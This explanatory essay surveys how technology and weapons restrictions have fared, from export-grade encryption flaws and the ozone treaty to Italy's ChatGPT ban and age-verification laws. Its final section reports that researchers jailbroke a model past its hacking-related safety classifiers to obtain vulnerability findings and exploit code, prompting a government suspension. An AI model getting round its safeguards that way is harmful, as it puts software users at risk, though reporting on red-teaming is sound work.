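Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed government permission to export it. Officials generally allowed exports with keys of at most 40 bits for scrambling data and 512 bits for RSA, the method browsers and servers used to agree on the shorter keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a network of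 computers to try them all, while the 128-bit keys allowed inside the United States had far too many. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations.

The weakness was deliberate, because American intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign communications. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000, but the weak options remained in software around the world. A browser and a web server have to agree on a type of encryption when they connect, and servers kept the weak types so that old browsers could still connect. Operators had little reason to remove an option that modern browsers never requested.

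In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit these leftovers. In the FREAK attack, someone who controlled part of the network, such as a wifi hotspot, changed the browser's opening message to request an export-grade RSA key. The server sent a 512-bit key, which several major browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then crack the key in several hours for about $100 of rented computing.

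Logjam was a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, another method for agreeing on a key. Many servers used the same 512-bit number, so after about a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

The DROWN attack could break connections that used only strong, modern encryption. The attacker records about 1,000 of these connections and sends altered copies of their opening messages to a server that still accepts export-grade encryption under SSLv2, an obsolete protocol. The export-grade key is short enough to guess, so the attacker can work out from the server's replies whether each altered message had a valid form. After about 40,000 tries, the attacker has enough information to find the key to one of the recorded connections. The researchers did this in under eight hours on rented computers, for about $440.

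| Attack | Made public | What the export rules had weakened | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | RSA keys | 26% of all HTTPS servers |
| Logjam | May 2015 | Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 8.4% of the top million HTTPS sites |
| DROWN | March 2016 | The ciphers that scramble the data | 33% of all HTTPS servers |

Banks and shops rely on HTTPS to encrypt web traffic. According to Silicon UK's *A Third Of All HTTPS Servers Are Vulnerable To DROWN OpenSSL Bug*, only 17% of HTTPS servers still accepted SSLv2. Another 16% were exposed because they shared a key with a server that accepted it, often the company's email server, so an operator could refuse SSLv2 on a website and still leave it open to attack.

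The attacks depended both on the weak encryption that the export rules created and on the poor maintenance that kept it in use. In 2011, five years before DROWN, the body that sets internet standards had told everyone to stop using SSLv2. In *Attack of the Week* (2016), the cryptographer Matthew Green blamed careless configuration and old devices that nobody updates. He also noted that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, had a setting that should have turned off SSLv2's ciphers but didn't.

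The figures in the table count servers that attackers could have exploited, and nobody knows how many they did. *The SSL DROWN Attack* (2017), a student's account, found no reports of DROWN attacks by April 2017, though some attacks may have gone unnoticed because eavesdroppers leave few traces. Nobody has measured the harm, so it cannot be weighed against whatever the intelligence agencies gained. The case does show that a weakness can outlast the rule that created it by more than 15 years.

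Browser makers removed the weak options after the attacks, and TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's encryption protocol, doesn't include them. The United States still regulates some encryption exports, but companies no longer have to weaken ordinary products to sell them abroad.

### Illegal images and the testing of AI models

Testing whether an AI model can produce sexual images of children means trying to make it produce them, and a successful test creates an illegal image. British law bans making or possessing such images, including computer-made ones that look like photographs. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing for this ability or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a repair had worked. In November 2025, peers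 heard in a House of Lords debate that testers could be prosecuted for images they created during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The government's solution, in amendments it proposed that month, is to let the Home Secretary give chosen organisations a legal defence for testing, attach conditions and withdraw permission from those that break them. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children. Some kind of authorisation makes sense, because a general exemption for anyone who claimed to be testing would have given offenders an easy excuse.

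The same law creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the law did not previously cover these models, only the images. Police investigators, intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom have their own defences. The testing defence matters even more for other organisations that need to study such a model, because possessing the model would otherwise be a crime.

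The bill became law only on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), although news reports in November 2025 had made the change sound finished. Greenberg wrote in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the government had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems, but the Act doesn't name any testers. Ministers have to write regulations, get both houses of Parliament to approve them and then authorise each organisation. The new offence also needs a further order before it applies, and in August 2026 the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed it as not yet in force.

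It's hard to say how much harm the old rules did. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the government factsheet implies that it found only 13 the year before. Better video models probably contributed more to this increase than the lack of testing. Better testing could help developers fix models that they run on their own servers, but offenders also download models and train them further on abuse images, and testing can't fix models they have already downloaded. The charity's chief executive, Kerry Smith, was rightly cautious in saying that the reform "could be a vital step".

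### Hacking and copyright law

Independent testers in the United States worry about federal laws that predate chatbots. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. A tester who uses a jailbreak, or opens a new account after a company closes the old one, could fear a claim under this law. In February 2024, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times* had paid someone to "hack" its products, referring to prompts that made ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. The newspaper was suing OpenAI at the time, but the accusation shows how a company might describe tests that embarrass it.

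The risk of prosecution has fallen. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who misuse information they are allowed to access don't break the law's ban on exceeding authorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing. It also fits some AI research badly, since a model that gives biased answers or dangerous advice may have no security flaw in the usual sense.

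Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 creates a separate risk, because it forbids people to get around technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. In October 2024 the Librarian followed the Copyright Office's advice and refused a new exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour by AI models. The Office thought that most of the obstacles researchers described came from account bans and companies' terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

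The Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that private rules may obstruct AI testing more than copyright law does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions discourages independent research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The evidence that researchers have dropped projects comes mostly from the researchers themselves, so the number of flaws missed as a result is unknown. Companies do hire and authorise outside testers, but they can leave out their harshest critics.

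Official testers can lose access too. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Limiting early access may make a dangerous model less likely to leak, but it also leaves fewer people to find flaws before release.

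## Restrictions that worked, and what they had in common

American bans on fireworks appear to have reduced injuries, especially to the eyes, without creating an illegal market anywhere near as large as the one in cannabis. Caulkins offers them as one counterexample to the claim, made by some critics of prohibition, that bans nearly always fail. He counts that claim among the common myths about illegal markets. Buyers can still get around the bans. Residents of Massachusetts, which forbids all consumer fireworks, can drive to shops in New Hampshire.

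Lawn mowers are a simpler case. Since 1982, American rules have required walk-behind rotary mowers to be sold with a blade that stops within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. It is hard to say how many fingers and toes this has saved, but there is no black market in the old kind of mower, because the legal kind cuts grass just as well.

Caulkins argues that people overlook successful bans because no troublesome market draws attention to them. Horse meat, unpasteurised milk, haggis and fugu (a poisonous fish) are banned in all or parts of the United States, and nobody is getting rich by smuggling them. Notorious bans are therefore a poor guide to how often bans fail. But even a long list of bans like the one on haggis would be weak evidence that bans work, since few Americans want haggis. Bans on things that earned companies a lot of money, or that governments thought they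 needed for their defence, are a harder test. A ban passes if it greatly reduces the harm it is aimed at without causing new harm of similar size.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

For decades, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

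Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned it into a near-total ban on production, from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 everywhere else.

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that runs the treaty. The ozone layer heals slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), sponsored by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, projects that ozone over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level around 2066. In 2026 the ozone hole covered 10.5 million square miles, making it the largest in a decade, which scientists blamed on unusual winds. It could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger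 if ozone-depleting substances had stayed at their 2000 level, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure depends on a guess about how much CFC use would have grown without the treaty, but preventing even far fewer deaths would be a large benefit.

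The ban also created an illegal market. In the mid-1990s, millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, which factories in Russia, China and India were allowed to make. Smugglers often labelled new gas as recycled gas, which was legal to trade. Customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. Estimates of the illegal trade at the time ranged from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year worldwide. Even the higher estimate is less than 4% of the roughly one million tonnes of CFCs the world made each year in the late 1980s.

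CFC smuggling declined as the cars that used CFCs wore out and after Russia used foreign money to close its plants in 2000. New cars used a different gas, so smugglers, unlike drug dealers, couldn't replace the customers they lost.

### The illicit CFC-11

The more serious violation came after 2010, when countries were reporting almost no CFC production. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking. To check, scientists measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world and calculate emissions from a simple balance:

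emissions = amount destroyed in the air − fall in the amount in the air

In 2019, for example, the atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. Sunlight destroys about 2% of that a year, or 100,000 tonnes, but the total fell by only about 1%, or 50,000 tonnes, so emissions must have been about 50,000 tonnes. The full calculation, which also allows for changes in winds and in the rate of destruction, gives 52,000 tonnes.

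From 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly than before, although it should have been falling faster. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that someone was probably making the chemical again. Researchers used wind data to trace plumes of polluted air that reached two monitoring stations in eastern Asia, and found that much of the extra gas came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of two related chemicals rose and fell there at about the same time as those of CFC-11. One is an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other is usually made along with it, so the pattern suggests new production rather than leaks from old foam.

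The table shows average emissions in tonnes a year, from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

| | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56,000 | 70,000 | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

After the discovery, China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement, and emissions fell back to their earlier level. Production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, so the decline may have begun before the discovery became public. The drop in eastern China accounts for about 60% of the global drop, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 90%. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra gas came from, because large parts of the world have no monitoring stations nearby.

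Much of the illegally produced CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which will leak it for years. NOAA estimates that the violation added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the stock of CFC-11 that has yet to escape. Even so, it expects the whole episode to raise ozone-depleting chlorine in the air by less than 2.5%.

A legal exemption may do more damage than the illegal factories did. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as ingredients for other chemicals (feedstocks), because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that industrial emissions are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that feedstocks and space debris could delay it by up to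 ten years.

Monitoring also remains patchy. In November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. They postponed a decision on proposals that included measures against illegal trade.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any investigation of itself.

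The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height.

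In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't inspect the site. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died in villages farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain. By the time the team could do this work, the Soviet Union no longer existed and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

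Biological weapons are hard to inspect even when a government cooperates. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a few vials can become a large stock within weeks. Inspectors therefore have no fixed quantity of material to count. Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters and expose commercial and military secrets.

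The convention may still have done some good. Most countries appear to have no biological weapons programme, and no government is known to have used such weapons on a large scale in war since 1975. But it's hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs were unreliable weapons and that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need them. The small number of known deaths is also poor evidence of safety, since a single release of smallpox could have killed far more people than the leak at Sverdlovsk.

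### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows only five of its members to have the bomb (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). The others promise not to build one and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work towards disarmament.

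Kennedy's warning could have been too pessimistic, because many countries never wanted a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence that restrictions worked, since both took steps towards a bomb and stopped under American pressure. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists told the CIA about its secret work. Both countries relied on the United States for their defence, so American threats had a strong influence, probably stronger than the treaty alone would have had.

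Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) makes a point much like Caulkins's. Miller argues that, since the late 1970s, the threat of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The sanctions that make the news are mostly against countries that the threat failed to deter, so sanctions look less effective than they are.

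India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Civilian nuclear technology also helped some weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

There was also an illegal market, in which the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold Iran, Libya and North Korea equipment or designs for enriching uranium. Western intelligence agencies broke up much of his network in 2003 and 2004, after it had operated for more than a decade.

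The treaty did little to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to around 12,000, mainly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War.

Efforts to enforce limits on the spread of weapons have sometimes been violent. The United States and Britain justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq largely by pointing to weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years that followed. The invading governments had other motives too, so enforcement accounts for only part of these deaths. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

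Whether the non-proliferation system has been worth these harms depends on how likely nuclear war would have been with 20 or more nuclear powers. Nobody can measure that directly. But a single bomb on a large city could kill more people than the war in Iraq did, so even a modest reduction in the risk could justify a lot of enforcement.

### Six conditions that favour a restriction

Caulkins wants legislatures, before passing a ban, to study the illegal market it is likely to create, much as developers have to study the environmental effects of a large project. The three large cases suggest six conditions to look for.

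| Condition | CFCs | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | For most uses | For countries with nuclear weapons | For countries with a strong ally |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes, at first |
| Inputs that can be tracked | Partly | No | Yes |
| Violations that can be detected | Yes, after a delay | Rarely | Often |
| Little demand from those who must comply | Yes, once substitutes existed | In most countries | In most countries |
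| Agreement between rival states | Yes | Only on paper | Mostly |

Three cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A trade with few suppliers, for instance, is usually easier to watch. There is also at least one case against each condition.

For a restriction to work, people who lose a product need a replacement that satisfies them and does less harm. The gases that replaced CFCs mostly did, although some are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022 ozone assessment. By contrast, when Purdue reformulated OxyContin, the easiest substitute for many users was heroin. The illegal use of CFC-11 in China counts against this condition, because foam makers there had legal alternatives. Some of them told investigators from the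 Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

**The restricted product had few suppliers.** A government can regulate five factories more easily than thousands of dealers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it came to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Sports betting companies, by contrast, have a strong incentive to oppose stricter rules. But having few suppliers helps only if new ones can't easily take their place. OxyContin had only one maker, and restricting it still sent users to heroin.

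Some restrictions worked because inspectors could track the inputs. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the type that can sustain an explosion, and bomb makers usually want about 90%. Raising the share takes large, specialised plants, so inspectors know what to look for and can count the material. This is why some supporters of AI controls compare advanced chips with enriched uranium. But the CFC ban succeeded without close control of ingredients. Factories still make carbon tetrachloride, the starting material for CFC-11, for legal uses. The ban could still work because CFC-11 escapes into the air, where scientists can measure it.

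**Violations can be detected.** The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile member countries had declared. Syria hid some of its weapons and went on using them, but inspectors later documented several of the attacks. Detection isn't enough without an effective response, though. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, 14 years before its first nuclear test. Other governments tried threats, sanctions and offers of aid, but none of them stopped it.

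**Those who had to comply had little demand for what was restricted.** American law lets companies pay people for their blood, but since 1978 the label has had to show whether the donor was paid. Hospitals want almost no blood from paid donors, so this rule ended most of the trade without a ban. Paying for the alternative can also lower demand. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help poorer countries comply.

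Some American programmes for repeat drunk drivers are evidence that a ban can work even where demand is strong. They forbid participants to drink and typically test their breath twice a day. Anyone who fails is jailed briefly, often immediately. Caulkins reports that the programmes have reduced arrests for drunk driving and domestic violence, as well as deaths from all causes. National Prohibition covered the same drug, but the police could not check on every drinker twice a day.

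**Rival states agreed on the restrictions.** A country that obeys a ban may fear falling behind a rival that does not. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, and neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. The Soviet Union told the United States, and pressure from both countries led South Africa to abandon the site.

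The Biological Weapons Convention counts against this condition, because the two rivals agreed and one cheated on a huge scale. Without inspections, Soviet leaders couldn't easily confirm that the Americans were keeping their promise either. According to the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, American intelligence had fed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme.

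## What restrictions on access to AI have done

A government can cut people off from an AI service much faster than from a drug, because one company usually runs the service and can switch it off within hours. Italy's regulator had ChatGPT shut off in 2023, and an American order in 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its newest Claude models. Both interruptions lasted less than a month, so they show how users and companies react in the first weeks but are weak evidence about the effects of a long ban.

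### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT, arguing that its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after making changes such as letting people in Europe object to the use of their data for training and asking users in Italy to confirm their age.

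Italian programmers lost ChatGPT overnight while programmers in nearby countries kept it, so economists could measure how useful it was to them. Three papers use the public activity logs of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Like the sports betting studies, all three compare the change in one place with the change elsewhere over the same period, so a general slowdown before Easter would not count as an effect of the ban.

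*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first paper on the ban, appeared within three weeks of it and reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means "releases", which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day about 2.4% of the developers in the sample made a release, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, so the 50% fall amounts to about a dozen fewer people releasing software each day. Releases by developers who listed no organisation did not clearly change, and neither did broader measures of activity in either group.

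The main results contain 16 estimates of the ban's effect, and only this one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One significant result in 16 could easily be luck, although Kreitmeir and Raschky named releases as their preferred measure.

They suggested that developers lost time looking for ways around the block. One way is a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country so that the user appears to be there. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Italians were clearly trying to evade the ban, but installing a VPN takes minutes, so that alone seems unlikely to have halved anyone's output for two days.

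A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed over 36,000 developers for four workdays before the ban began and four after, and found no systematic fall in output among experienced developers. Less experienced developers, defined as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to do any productive work on a given day in the first two business days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes.

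One explanation is that ChatGPT was giving beginners bad code in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Even in this paper, the ban did some harm, since the chance that a developer closed an "issue" (a reported bug or task) on a given day fell by nearly a third, from only about 1.4%.

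*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 developers over 16 weeks and again found losses. Output fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over all four weeks of the ban. The newest quarter of users lost the most, about 15%, the opposite of the 2024 result.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
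| Period | 2 workdays before and after | 4 workdays before and after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Measure | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| All users | Down about 50%, only among those with an organisation | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No clear change | Up about 10% for two days | Down 15.2% |

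Bonabi and colleagues think the 2024 study was too short, because programmers plan, write, test and revise over weeks. That can't fully explain the disagreement, since they estimate a bigger fall for the first week than for the month. The measures also differ, so a developer who makes three changes in a day instead of five counts as equally active in the 2024 paper but as 40% less productive in the 2025 one. Yet Kreitmeir and Raschky say their findings were broadly the same when they counted actions, so some of the disagreement remains unexplained.

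The 2025 results also have some oddities. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, but less than 1% lower in the third. The first week led up to Easter, and the fourth included Liberation Day, an Italian holiday that fell on a Tuesday. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for public holidays but not for the extra days people take off around them. They also found that after ChatGPT came back, Italian developers reviewed and discussed code almost 10% more than before the ban. Restoring access should only return developers to their earlier level, so something else may have been changing in Italy.

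The studies also disagree about what else developers could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither was available in Italy yet. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was available, but it cost money. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, so few developers seem to have switched to it.

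These papers support at most a modest loss of output, probably less than 10%. The 2024 paper's overall estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the share of developers at work. None of the papers estimates the value of the privacy changes that OpenAI made, so they cannot show whether the ban did more good than harm. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. People and companies rely on AI far more in 2026, so losing it for a month would probably hurt them more.

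### Age checks on adult websites

Searches for VPNs show that people wanted to get around the Italian ban, but not how many succeeded. Laws that require pornography websites to check their visitors' ages provide much better evidence about online evasion. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and 25 American states had such a law in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law by six votes to three in June 2025.

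These laws target children, but in many states they shut out adults too, because Pornhub, the best-known site, chose to block everyone there instead of checking ages. Other large sites, some based abroad, ignored the laws.

*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) measured the response through Google searches. It compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that didn't, as Noah Spencer did for Oregon's Measure 110. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower than in the comparison states. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs 24% higher. The researchers published their plan in advance and got similar results from thousands of variations of the analysis, so they can't have picked a convenient version.

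The 51% and 48% figures have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show that the laws reduced viewing by 3%. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, since regular visitors may type the address directly. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), acknowledges that Google's data don't show anyone's age.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided the first two problems by using the browsing records of individual people. They describe what became of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

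- 50 hours were at sites that never restricted access, and stayed there.
- 30 hours continued at the restricted sites through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones.
- 10 hours stopped.

Of the 50 hours of viewing that the restrictions affected, people kept 60% by using a VPN, moved 20% to another site and gave up 20%, so total viewing fell by about 10%. The laws hurt the companies that obeyed them much more than they reduced viewing as a whole.

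The figure of 30 hours can be consistent with a rise of only 24% in searches for VPNs, because a person who finds a VPN once can use it for months, and many people already had one. Lang and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults said they used VPNs.

Britain's age-check rules took effect nationwide on 25 July 2025, and the media regulator Ofcom can fine sites that ignore them. All ten of the most popular pornography sites there now check ages, as do most of the top 100, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of Ofcom's findings. In the first month, British visits fell by 31% at Pornhub, 28% at xHamster and 24% at XVideos, the technology news site DIGIT reported. XVideos, a Czech company, had not complied with the American state laws, so the drop in its British traffic suggests that a rule's effect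 depends greatly on who enforces it.

British users also turned to VPNs, though many seem to have stopped. Ofcom figures cited in Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* put the number of daily VPN users at about 650,000 before the rules, 1.5 million in mid-August and 900,000 by November. The British visitor count leaves out anyone who watches through a VPN, so the fall in visits overstates the fall in viewing.

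Pornhub claims a much larger loss and says people left for sites without checks, according to BBC News' *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. The company has a reason to stress this, since it wants devices to check ages instead of websites. Ofcom responds that over three quarters of daily traffic to the top 100 sites goes to sites that check ages. Up to a quarter therefore goes to sites that don't, and the figure excludes traffic to thousands of smaller sites.

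Even an accurate measure of total viewing wouldn't show whether the rules protect children, because children account for little of it. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% of those who went online had visited a pornography service. One child accounted for more than half of the time the group spent on these services, so Ofcom had to analyse that child separately. A law could stop many young children from stumbling on these sites while leaving adult viewing almost unchanged, or it could cut adult viewing sharply while determined teenagers used VPNs to get around it.

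As with OxyContin, much depended on which substitutes the rules left available. Anyone with a VPN can get around a location-based block, whether the service is Pornhub or ChatGPT. A restriction is much harder to evade if the company switches the product off worldwide, as happened with two of Anthropic's models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safety classifiers blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in important software. Anthropic calls this programme Project Glasswing.

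Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Their prompts got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government, and on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The National Law Review (2026) calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls had focused on the chips that run such models.

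The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and many of them reached the models through programs that other companies had built. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans.

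The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

There are two accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it involved only routine defensive work. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, even the small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, keeping Fable 5 from a hacker would have achieved very little, because the hacker could have used one of the other models.

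The government has said less. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the National Law Review. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and that officials had worked with the company to analyse and approve Fable 5. Neither statement addresses the point about weaker models.

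Independent writers have mostly accepted Anthropic's test results without repeating the tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* concludes that the results support the view that people had oversold this class of model's hacking abilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the Amazon researchers obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack, whereas Anthropic describes the same material as defensive. Both descriptions can be true, because someone must find a flaw before repairing or exploiting it. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

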